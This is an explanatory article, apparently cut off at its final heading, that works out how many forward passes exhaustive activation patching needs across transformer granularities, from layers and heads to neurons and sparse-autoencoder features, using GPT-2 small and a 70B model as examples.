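# How many forward passes exhaustive activation patching takes in transformers

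## One patch and the forward passes it takes

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and stores its activations, the intermediate values it computes. The experimenter then runs the network on a slightly different input and, partway through, overwrites one activation with the value stored from the first run. If this changes the output, that activation carries information that differs between the two inputs and that the output depends on. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks have learned. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models.

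Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for activation patching. They advise against "causal tracing" because some papers use it only for the variant in which random noise added to the input replaces a second prompt.

Each activation tested needs its own forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers this acceptable for small models or coarse patches but impractical for large models or very fine patches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, warn that the number of passes can reach the millions or billions on the largest models. Dividing the model more finely, lengthening the prompt and adding prompts each multiply the count. These three factors are missing from the common summary that testing everything takes little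 compute on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and is infeasible on a model with 70 billion.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token's place in the prompt, called its token position. This list, the residual stream, is a running total that every layer reads and adds its result to.

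A layer does this in two steps. The attention heads first work in parallel to carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt, from input tokens to logits.

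TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, explains that the output of an attention step is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the output of an MLP is the sum of its neurons' outputs plus a constant. An experimenter can therefore overwrite the contribution of a whole layer, one head or one neuron, at a single position or at all of them. A site is one activation that the experimenter can overwrite on its own, such as the output of one head at one position. Granularity is the size of the unit chosen as a site. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, which is a coarse unit, and then moving to smaller ones.

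Two models serve as examples throughout.

| | GPT-2 small | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 80 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 64 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 32,768 |
| Residual stream, numbers per position | 768 | 8,192 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 70 billion |

The right-hand column gives the dimensions of Chinchilla, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced and Kramár and colleagues use in their own example of a count. In both models, the number of neurons per layer is four times the width of the residual stream. The width for GPT-2 small comes from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and the number of neurons comes from Modular's *Step 01*. *model params* lists 124 million parameters for GPT-2 small, while the TransformerLens tutorial lists 80 million. The lower figure probably leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors,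 since that table has 50,257 × 768, or about 39 million, parameters.

### One patch, step by step

The running example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which Nanda also uses. The sensible next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of sentence as a test case called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score. A single-token answer also makes forward passes easier to count, because a model normally runs once for every token it writes.

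The prompt has 15 tokens, made up of thirteen words, a comma and a start token that the library adds at the front. The corrupted version differs only in the eleventh token. Its second half has "Mary gave the bag to", so the right answer becomes "John". The two versions form a prompt pair, which consists of a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs in a chosen detail. Both need the same number of tokens so that position 11 in one corresponds to position 11 in the other.

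Everything the prompts share, such as the grammar or the fact that a name should come next, produces much the same activations in both runs. A patch leaves those alone, and whatever effect it has comes from the one detail that changed. The experiment then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count as three forward passes:

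1. The clean run. The model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter records the output scores.
3. The patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again. When it reaches the chosen site, say the residual stream entering layer 7 at position 11, the experimenter replaces the 768 numbers there with those from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the altered values.

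The first two are baseline runs, since nobody interferes with them. To read the result, the experimenter takes the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" at the last position, the logit difference. TransformerLens ran nearly this pair, with "shops" in place of "store", and got +3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one. A patched run usually lands somewhere in between. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

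effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A patched run with a logit difference of zero would score 3.202 / 6.539, or about 0.49, so a patch can reach that score by removing the preference for "John" without restoring the one for "Mary".

Nanda ran this experiment on the residual stream at every layer and position. The only position where a patch restores the right answer is the second name in the early layers and the final token in the late layers, changing at layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues had traced the heads that move the information to the final token.

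### Two directions

The patch above puts a clean value into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. It tests whether one site is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way: the experimenter puts a corrupted value into the clean run and watches whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the model needs that site. Kramár and colleagues define the noising effect of a site *n* as

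I(n) = L(M(clean, with n set to its corrupted value)) − L(M(clean))

where M is the model and L is whatever measure of the output the experimenter has chosen.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that reads from two others, A and B. Suppose C works only if A and B both carry the right value. Denoising just one of them doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still wrong. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

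Noising and denoising each take two baseline runs and one patched run per site, so the direction doesn't affect the number of forward passes. An experimenter who wants both directions doubles the patched runs but can reuse the baseline runs if they stored activations from both.

### From one patch to a sweep

Testing a second site on the same prompt pair takes one more run. The clean run computes the value of every site in the model, so one stored copy is enough for any number of patches, and every patched run can be compared with the same corrupted run. Testing S sites on one prompt pair therefore takes two baseline runs and S patched runs.

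A second prompt pair shares nothing with the first, because its activations are different everywhere the experimenter wants to patch. It needs its own baselines and its own S patched runs. For P prompt pairs the count is

passes = P × (2 + S)

Zhang and Nanda's three passes are the case P = 1, S = 1, where two of the three are baselines. With ten sites, the baselines are 2 passes out of 12. Nanda's residual-stream experiment on the 15-token prompt has 12 layers × 15 positions = 180 sites, so it takes 182 passes, and the baselines are about 1% of them. With that many sites or more, the pass count is approximately P × S. Kramár and colleagues likewise describe the compute required as proportional to the product of the number of components and the number of prompt pairs.

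The formula counts each patched copy of a prompt as one pass, even when a graphics processor handles many copies together in one batch. Batching saves time, but the model still does the arithmetic for each copy. The 2 in the formula includes a run on the corrupted prompt. Zero ablation, an older technique in which the experimenter overwrites a site with zeros, has no corrupted prompt to run, so it takes 1 + S passes per prompt.

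The formula does not include the number of output measures. Zhang and Nanda compare the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved from that of the clean run. All three are functions of the output scores, which every run produces in full. For GPT-2 small, these are 50,257 numbers at the last position, about 200 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so an experimenter can keep them and choose a measure later.

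Computing several metrics is worthwhile because they can give different results. Wang and colleagues identified two heads that push the model away from the correct name. Zhang and Nanda later patched heads one at a time on this task, corrupting the prompt by swapping one name for the other. They detected one of the two heads when they measured probability, and both when they measured logit difference or KL divergence.

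### Why two sites need two runs

An obvious way to save passes would be to overwrite two sites in the same run. The trouble is that the run then returns one logit difference, and nothing in it tells the experimenter how much came from which site. In a purely linear network there would at least be a way around this. The joint effect would equal the sum of the two single effects, so known sums could be solved for their parts. Better still, the gradient of the output would give every single effect exactly. (Attribution patching, Nanda's fast approximation, treats the network as if this were true.)

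Transformers are not linear, so the effect of patching two components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The function that sets a head's attention weights, the neurons' activation function and the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer all respond to a change by an amount that depends on their other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that needs both A and B. Denoising A or B alone has no effect, but denoising both restores the behaviour completely, and one could not predict this from the two separate results.

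Patches at sites in different layers can also interfere with each other. Suppose an early head influences the output partly by feeding a later head. If the experimenter overwrites both, the later head's output is fixed at its stored value, so the early head can no longer affect the model's output through it.

GPT-2 small has a well-documented case of later parts reacting to a change in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name to the output, and overwriting any one of them along its direct route to the output greatly reduced the logit difference. But when they replaced the output of all three heads with averages over other prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed these backup heads because training randomly switched off parts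 of the network, but they did not test this.

Such compensation affects single patches too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which backup components made up about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, leaving only 30% visible in the output. A patched run measures the change in the output after everything downstream has responded, and measuring this for a particular site requires changing only that site.

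### What "exhaustive" covers

An exhaustive sweep patches every site of the chosen granularity, one site per run. The code listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* loops over every combination of the index ranges it receives. With 12 layers and 15 positions, that makes 180 sites, and the library returns one value of the output measure for each.

An exhaustive sweep tests every site of one kind, one at a time. A sweep over heads leaves individual neurons untested, and no such sweep covers pairs or larger groups of sites, which are far more numerous. Such a sweep also includes patches whose results are known beforehand. In the running example, the first ten tokens are the same in both prompts, and a GPT-2 model computes each position only from that position and the ones before it. The stored values at those ten positions are therefore identical to the ones they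 replace, so 120 of the 180 residual-stream patches change nothing.

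## Whole layers, attention heads and token positions

The coarsest common sweep patches one layer at a time, at all token positions at once. Each layer takes one forward pass, whether the patch overwrites one position or 15. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the 70B model has 80, so the sweep takes 14 passes on the first and 82 on the second, including the two baseline runs.

In this sweep the experimenter has to patch what a layer adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. If the whole stream entering layer 7 were replaced with its clean-run values at every position, the model would compute all later layers from those values and return exactly the clean output. The same would happen at any other layer, so all 12 patches would score 1 whatever the model had learned.

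Patching the residual stream at a single position is informative because the other 14 positions keep their corrupted values. Nanda's experiment on GPT-2 small has 12 layers × 15 positions = 180 sites to patch, and the same experiment on the 70B model would have 80 × 15 = 1,200.

Kramár and colleagues mention an even coarser unit, a sliding window of adjacent layers. A window of w layers fits into a model of L layers in L − w + 1 ways. In the 70B model, windows of ten layers give 71 sites, only nine fewer than single layers do, and each patch replaces ten times as much.

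### Attention and MLP outputs

Patching each layer's attention output and MLP output separately doubles the number of sites, to 24 in GPT-2 small and 160 in the 70B model. Patching each position separately as well raises these counts to 360 and 2,400.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that sweeps reward models in this way. Reward models give a text a single score and guide the training of language models. In each patched run, the library overwrites one attention or MLP output across the whole text and records the change in the score. Nadaf applied it to two reward models with 32 layers each, so every sweep had 64 sites. Sweeping both models on one pair of answers from each of three categories (helpfulness, correctness and safety) took six sweeps, or 384 patched runs. Nadaf also examined about 695 pairs per model with measurements that take less compute and need no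 patching. Sweeping all of those pairs would have taken about 44,480 patched runs per model.

### Attention heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 layers × 12 heads), and the 70B model has 5,120 (80 layers × 64 heads). Patching each head separately at each position of the 15-token prompt gives 2,160 sites in GPT-2 small and 76,800 in the 70B model.

These numbers grow much more slowly than the models do. The 70B model has about 565 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but fewer than 7 times as many layers and about 36 times as many heads. Much of the extra size comes from wider layers, which do not change the layer count. Each pass still takes far more computation on the larger model.

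The count for heads also depends on which parts of a head are patched separately. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to set the attention weights, and its output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions. The counts above treat only this output as a site. Kramár and colleagues treat the query, key, value and output as four separate sites, which gives 576 sites in GPT-2 small and 20,480 in the 70B model before multiplying by the number of positions. Two sweeps over "all heads" can therefore differ by a factor of four in forward passes on the same model and prompt.

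The extra runs give more specific information about each head. Patching a head's output at the final token captures everything the head contributes there. Patching only its query at that token tests whether the difference between the prompts lies in where the head attends from there. Patching its key or value at position 11 tests what the head's outputs at position 11 and later take from the changed name. Kramár and colleagues keep the output as a fourth site partly because a head may have the same query on both prompts, in which case patching the query would have no effect even if the head matters.

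Many newer models have fewer keys and values than heads. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and one value at each position, while each head keeps its own query. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, has 64 heads per layer in eight groups. At each position, a layer then has 64 queries, 8 keys, 8 values and 64 outputs, or 144 sites instead of 256. Over 80 layers, that makes 11,520 sites instead of 20,480, and a 15-token prompt has 172,800 instead of 307,200. A sweep over head outputs alone still has 5,120 sites per position, because sharing does not reduce the number of outputs. Patching a shared key also alters eight heads at once. Finding out which of the eight matters requires giving each head its own copy of the key and patching the copies separately, which brings back the larger count.

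The table gives the number of sites for one prompt pair, and the total number of forward passes is two more than that. The last two columns are for the running example, in which only five positions can have an effect.

| Site | GPT-2 small, all positions together | 70B, all positions together | GPT-2 small, 15 positions | 70B, 15 positions | GPT-2 small, 5 positions | 70B, 5 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
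| Layer | 12 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 | 60 | 400 |
| Attention or MLP output | 24 | 160 | 360 | 2,400 | 120 | 800 |
| Head output | 144 | 5,120 | 2,160 | 76,800 | 720 | 25,600 |
| Query, key, value and output of each head | 576 | 20,480 | 8,640 | 307,200 | 2,880 | 102,400 |

### Positions that cannot matter

The number of positions worth patching can be smaller than the prompt length. In the running pair, patches at the ten positions before the changed name have no effect at any granularity, so only positions 11 to 15 need patching. This cuts the sweep to a third of its size. For head outputs in the 70B model, it reduces the number of patched runs from 76,800 to 25,600 with no loss of information.

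If a prompt has T tokens and the first difference is at token d, the multiplier is T − d + 1. This counts every token from the first difference onwards, including those that are the same in both prompts. In the running example, "gave the bag to" does not change, but the model computes its activations there partly from the name before it.

The choice of corrupted prompt can therefore change the pass count more than prompt length. To study whether the model keeps track of the order of the names, Nanda suggests a second corrupted prompt for the same sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". It is also 15 tokens long, but it first differs from the original sentence at token 3, so patching can have an effect at 13 positions. The head sweep on the 70B model rises from 25,600 patched runs to 66,560.

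Kramár and colleagues used both closely matched and unrelated prompt pairs. The prompts in one pair ask which country a city is in, Barcelona in one and Beijing in the other. Each prompt has seven tokens, and patching can have an effect at four of those positions. Another pair consists of two unrelated texts of 13 tokens each. They share only the start token, so the sweep includes 12 of the 13 positions.

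A few more results follow from the structure of the model. They differ between the kinds of site:

- For the residual stream entering the first layer, only position 11 differs between the two prompts, since no attention head has run yet. The patches at positions 12 to 15 have no effect. The patch at position 11 amounts to changing the name in the prompt, so it must score exactly 1. This leaves 55 of the 60 patches in GPT-2 small with an unknown result, and 395 of the 400 in the 70B model.
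- For head outputs, the last layer has sites with no effect. A head there adds its output to the stream at its own position, and no later attention step can carry it to the final token, where the experimenter reads the scores. The outputs at positions 11 to 14 are therefore irrelevant. This removes 48 of the 720 patched runs in GPT-2 small and 256 of the 25,600 in the 70B model.
- For keys and values, the last layer has no such sites at positions 11 to 14, because the heads at the final token still read them. The queries at those four positions have no effect, since they only influence outputs that go nowhere.

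The saving in the last layer shrinks as models get deeper, from 7% of the head patches in the 12-layer model to 1% in the 80-layer one. Skipping the prompts' shared opening removes two thirds of the head patches in both models.

### Prompts of unequal length

All of this assumes that the two prompts have the same number of tokens. If the corrupted prompt contained a rarer name that the tokenizer splits in two, it would have 16 tokens instead of 15, and "gave" would be at position 13 instead of 12. Patching position 12 would then replace the activation for the second half of the name with the clean prompt's activation for "gave". The first ten positions would still match, but patching them changes nothing. Patching all positions together would also fail, because 15 activations cannot replace 16 one for one.

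Experimenters can instead match tokens by their role. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They drew the questions independently, so the answer labels A, B, C and D were at different positions in different prompts. In one experiment, they replaced the keys of certain heads at the four labels and the queries at the final token with those from the matching tokens of another question. The patched heads still favoured the letter that was correct for that other question. The researchers took this as partial evidence that these heads do not rely on exact positions.

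Matching by role fixes the number of positions at five here, however long the questions are. But the sweep then leaves out every token without a counterpart, such as the words of the question itself. Another problem is that GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, so an activation moved from position 15 to position 16 may also carry information about the wrong position.

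### Published sweeps at 70 billion parameters

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a head sweep on Llama 2 70B to find the heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. The model has 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, the same as Chinchilla. Each clean prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. In the corrupted prompts, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any task.

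They ran 100 clean prompts per task and averaged each head's output at the final token. For each head, they then ran 25 corrupted prompts per task, replaced the head's output at the final token with its average, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Because the patch is an average and goes in only at the final token, the prompts can differ in length, and the position multiplier is 1.

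The passes for one task are

100 + 25 × (1 + 5,120) = 128,125

of which 128,000 are patched runs. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over all tasks of a certain type that the model could do. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, 18 tasks qualified, which makes 201,600 patched runs. The same number of tasks on Llama 2 70B would take about 2.3 million passes.

Single heads had small effects. Even the strongest head in Llama 2 70B raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.037 on average. Still, when Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the 100 top-ranked heads and inserted the sum into prompts that contained no examples, accuracy over six tasks rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

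This sweep covers every head, but only at one token position. In the format that Todd and colleagues used, each example takes roughly nine tokens, so a prompt has about 90 tokens. Patching every head at every position would take about 11.5 million runs per task.

Lieberum and colleagues also worked at this scale and concluded that activation patching and two related techniques "naturally scale" to Chinchilla, but they did not patch every component. They first screened 5,200 candidates (5,120 heads and 80 MLPs) by direct effect, which is the part of a component's influence on the scores that does not pass through later components. The scores are a sum of these contributions when the final rescaling is held fixed, so one ordinary forward pass gives the direct effect of every component. The screening used 128 prompts.

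It left 32 heads and 13 MLPs, which together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues patched these 45 components one at a time on 1,024 prompts, for a total of 46,080 patched runs. Patching all 5,200 candidates on as many prompts would have taken 5.3 million runs. The study therefore shows that single patches work on a 70B model and that tens of thousands of them are feasible, but it does not show that an exhaustive sweep over many prompts is feasible.

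The screening is also a weak substitute for a sweep. Lieberum and colleagues found that direct effects only loosely matched the patching results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched. One head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it supplies information to the heads that pick the letter. That head was among the 45, but the screening can easily miss a component that works only through others. Nadaf found an even weaker match in the two reward models, where the rank correlation between direct contribution and patching effect averaged −0.256 in one and −0.027 in the other. Each average comes from three pairs of answers, so the exact values mean little, but neither suggests that direct effects can replace patching.

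### Where coarse sweeps become expensive

Kramár and colleagues write that exhaustive patching can be "prohibitively expensive" for the most advanced models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) make a similar point about exhaustive, fine-grained patching on large models with many components.

The qualification "fine-grained" matters because sweeps over larger components are feasible on the 70B model. For the 15-token prompt, a complete sweep over layers and positions takes 1,202 passes. One over head outputs and positions takes 76,802, which is fewer than Todd and colleagues ran for a single task, with prompts several times longer. Even the sweep with four sites per head needs only 102,400 patched runs at the five positions that can have an effect. Kramár and colleagues also note that researchers often patch larger components on short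 prompts without compute being a problem. Their concern is with small components, above all neurons.

They make an exception for long prompts. With 1,024 tokens that all differ, the layer sweep on the 70B model grows to 81,920 sites, slightly more than the head sweep on the 15-token prompt, and the head sweep grows to 5.2 million. Prompt length can therefore matter more than model size. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt it has 120,000 combinations of head and position, more than the 70B model has on the 15-token prompt.

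Even a layer sweep can take many runs when there are many inputs. Wulff and Cangelosi studied two models that control robots, one of which has a 32-layer module for producing movements. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks and altered the instructions in five ways. For each kind of alteration that applied at every sampled moment, patching each of the 32 layers once per moment would take 320,000 runs. They first used attribution patching to choose layers, then patched only those.

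## Individual neurons

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. At each token position, it computes a weighted sum of the MLP's input and passes the result through an activation function, which turns strongly negative values into roughly zero. The output is a single number, which the MLP multiplies by a fixed list of output weights before adding the product to the residual stream. Patching a neuron at one position overwrites that number.

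Kramár and colleagues use the value after the activation function as the site. They note that patching the value before the function would work equally well, because the rest of the model only receives the neuron's output. An ordinary neuron is therefore one site per position, while an attention head can be up to four.

The number of sites is layers × neurons per layer × positions. At each position, GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 sites and the 70B model has 80 × 32,768 = 2,621,440.

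| Positions patched separately | GPT-2 small | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (all positions together) | 36,864 | 2,621,440 |
| 5 (the running example from the changed name onwards) | 184,320 | 13,107,200 |
| 15 (the whole running example) | 552,960 | 39,321,600 |
| 1,024 | 37,748,736 | 2,684,354,560 |

As with heads, neurons in the last layer only matter at the final token, so the five-position sweep can skip another 12,288 patches in GPT-2 small and 131,072 in the 70B model.

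The 70B model has 71 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small. This is about twice the increase in heads, but much smaller than the increase in parameters, because each neuron in the larger model also has more weights.

### The figure of 2.7 billion

Kramár and colleagues illustrate the problem with Chinchilla 70B, which has about 2.7 billion neuron sites (80 × 32,768 × 1,024) on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. This is the last entry in the table.

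The count for the 70B model on the 1,024-token prompt is about 4,900 times the count for GPT-2 small on the 15-token prompt. The larger model accounts for a factor of 71 and the longer prompt for a factor of 68, so GPT-2 small on 1,024 tokens has nearly as many sites as the 70B model on 15.

The figure also holds only if every position needs testing. If two 1,024-token prompts first differ at the fifth token from the end, the sweep takes 13.1 million patched runs, the same as in the running example, although each run processes a longer prompt.

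### The sweeps on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues ran neuron sweeps themselves on a smaller model. They needed the true effects to check how well faster methods find the neurons with the largest effects. They used models from the *Pythia* family, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for research on how language models change with training and size.

The largest model, Pythia-12B, has 36 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. Biderman and colleagues report 11,327,027,200 parameters outside the embedding tables. A standard transformer of this shape has exactly that many parameters if each layer has 20,480 neurons, four times the width of the stream. The model therefore has 36 × 20,480 = 737,280 neurons.

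One of the prompt pairs was the seven-token pair about Barcelona and Beijing. Patching every neuron takes 5,160,960 runs at all seven positions, or 2,949,120 at only the four positions that can have an effect. Kramár and colleagues do not give the number of runs or say whether they skipped the other three positions.

Their results indicate that they did measure every neuron. They plot the true rank of neurons on this pair against the rank that attribution patching gives them, and count how many passes each method needs to find all of the top neurons. Their appendices contain such counts, and the distribution of true effects, for four sizes of Pythia. The same calculation gives the minimum for each:

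| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons | Patched runs at 4 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 393,216 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 | 524,288 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 | 1,310,720 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 20,480 | 737,280 | 2,949,120 |

Pythia's design makes some further patches unnecessary. In each layer, the MLP reads the same input as the attention heads, not their output. The first MLP therefore receives no information from other positions, so its neurons have the same values on both prompts everywhere except at the name. Skipping the first-layer patches where the values match, and the last-layer patches that cannot affect the output, removes 122,880 runs, or 4%, from the sweep on Pythia-12B.

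The appendices also cover the pair of unrelated texts, which differ at 12 positions and so take at least 8.8 million runs to sweep on Pythia-12B. A third test used 100 prompt pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an". The prompts in each pair differ over the last six tokens, so patching every neuron on every pair would take about 442 million runs. Kramár and colleagues also report Pythia-12B results for this test but do not say whether they patched every neuron on all 100 pairs.

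Sweeps of several million passes are therefore possible on a 12-billion-parameter model. The running example needs 13.1 million passes on the 70B model. That is about one and a half times as many as the pair of unrelated texts needs on Pythia-12B, though each pass goes through a model roughly six times as large. A 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion sites, about 300 times the number of passes in the Pythia-12B sweep.

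### Gated MLPs

Many newer models use a different kind of neuron. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 among the models with gated MLPs. A gated neuron has two lists of input weights, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, and therefore computes two weighted sums of the same input. One of them, the gate, goes through the activation function, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other sum:

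a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input, g and u are the two lists of weights, and SiLU is a common activation function. The product a is one number, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's output weights as before.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines the neuron as the product a, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also intervenes on this number in its neuron experiments, so the usual count does not double. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 gated neurons each, or 2,293,760 in total, an eighth fewer than the 70B model with Chinchilla's shape. Over the five positions of the running example, Llama 2 70B has 11.5 million sites.

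An experimenter could also patch the gate and the other sum separately. This would show whether a neuron responds differently to the two prompts because its gate opens or because the other sum changes. It would triple the count to 34.4 million if the product is still patched as well.

The product should remain a site, because patching its two factors separately can miss a neuron. Suppose the activated gate is 1 and the other sum is 4 in the clean run, and both are 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either factor alone gives a product of 0, while restoring the product gives 4.

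### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them at each position. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and the router in each layer selects two. Each expert has 14,336 gated neurons, so the model has 32 × 8 × 14,336 = 3,670,016 neurons. This is more than the 70B model has, but only a quarter of Mixtral's neurons, 917,504, run at any one position.

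If the router selects the same experts on both prompts, the neurons in the other six experts have no value to patch. Skipping them reduces the number of sites for five positions from 18.4 million to 4.6 million without approximation.

However, the router may select different experts on the two prompts. A neuron that runs only on the corrupted prompt has no stored clean value, so the natural patch is to set its contribution to zero. If a neuron runs only on the clean prompt, the experimenter would have to add its stored contribution to the corrupted run, where its expert is inactive. Standard patching code may do neither. Covering both cases means patching the neurons of up to four experts per layer and position, so the count for five positions is between 4.6 and 9.2 million.

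Mixtral multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight from the router before adding it to the residual stream. The experimenter therefore also has to choose between overwriting only a neuron's activation, which leaves this weight at its corrupted value, and overwriting the neuron's weighted contribution, which changes both. Either option takes the same number of passes.

### Fewer positions

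If each run patches a neuron at all positions at once, the number of runs no longer depends on prompt length. The 70B model then needs slightly fewer patched runs than the smallest complete sweep on Pythia-12B for the Barcelona prompt.

Patching a neuron at all positions at once does not show where in the prompt the neuron matters. It can also miss a neuron that raises the score for "Mary" at one position and lowers it at another, because the two effects can cancel. Patching each position separately would show both effects.

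Another option is to patch at only one position. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an early study of gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that", replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", and measured how the probability of "he" changed relative to "she". They patched neurons only at the profession. Patching from the profession onwards would have tripled the number of forward passes for a four-word prompt like this one.

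Vig and colleagues also defined a neuron differently, as one number in the model's representation of a word at a given layer. In GPT-2 small, this is one of the 768 numbers in the residual stream. The token embeddings and 12 layers together have 13 × 768 = 9,984 of these neurons, about a quarter of the 36,864 in the MLPs. The study combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 examples. Even with restricted positions, patching every neuron once on every example takes 28.7 million runs.

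They saved more computation by testing neurons in groups. To find out how many neurons reproduce the full effect, they ranked the neurons by individual effect and selected them in sets of 96 "for computational reasons". Going through the whole ranking this way takes 104 joint patches per example. They rejected a greedy search, which retests all remaining neurons after each choice, because it needed too much computation.

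The older definition is still in use. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia-12B with 37 layers and 5,120 neurons per layer, which gives 189,440 neurons instead of 737,280. The extra layer is probably the embeddings, as in Vig and colleagues' count. The number of passes needed to patch "all neurons" in the same model can therefore differ by a factor of about four, even before accounting for the choice of positions.

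### Whether neurons are the right unit

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge growing evidence that single neurons often do not correspond to meaningful parts of a computation. A model may represent a piece of information, such as which name appeared second, as a pattern across many neurons, and one neuron may belong to several patterns.

A complete sweep can return correct results that are hard to use. Suppose 100 neurons in one layer each carry 1% of the information about the name, and their effects add up. Patching them one at a time gives 100 effects of about 0.01, which are easy to overlook among half a million others. Patching the output of the whole MLP at that position would show the full effect in one run.

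Vig and colleagues' results look like an extreme case of this. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons reinforce each other. But part of the gap may come from their measure, the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. If ten patches each raise such a ratio by 50%, the separate effects add up to 5, but all ten together multiply the ratio by 58, an effect of 57. This happens even if the patches' effects on the logit difference add up exactly.

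They also found that patching the top 4% of neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. The effect was fairly concentrated, but 4% of 9,984 neurons is still about 400, and the ranking does not show which of them work together.

A sweep over neurons shows which single neurons change the output when patched. If the model computes with patterns across neurons, that may be the wrong thing to measure, and running more passes does not help. An experimenter cannot test every possible pattern, because even two neurons can combine in infinitely many proportions. An exhaustive sweep over patterns needs a finite list of them, which sparse autoencoders provide.

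## Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called a dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its value, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary misses. Training keeps the error small while using few nonzero values. At any one token position most features are therefore exactly zero, and the others are active features.

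Researchers use features mainly because they are easier to interpret than neurons. In an earlier version of the same paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine-learning researchers to rate both from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. ("Neuron" here includes single numbers in the residual stream, as it did for Vig and colleagues.)

To patch one feature at one position, the experimenter gives it its value from the clean run and leaves the other features and the error as they were in the corrupted run. This moves the activation along a single direction:

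patched x = corrupted x + (clean fᵢ − corrupted fᵢ) × vᵢ

Each feature needs its own forward pass, like a head or a neuron.

### The reconstruction error as a site

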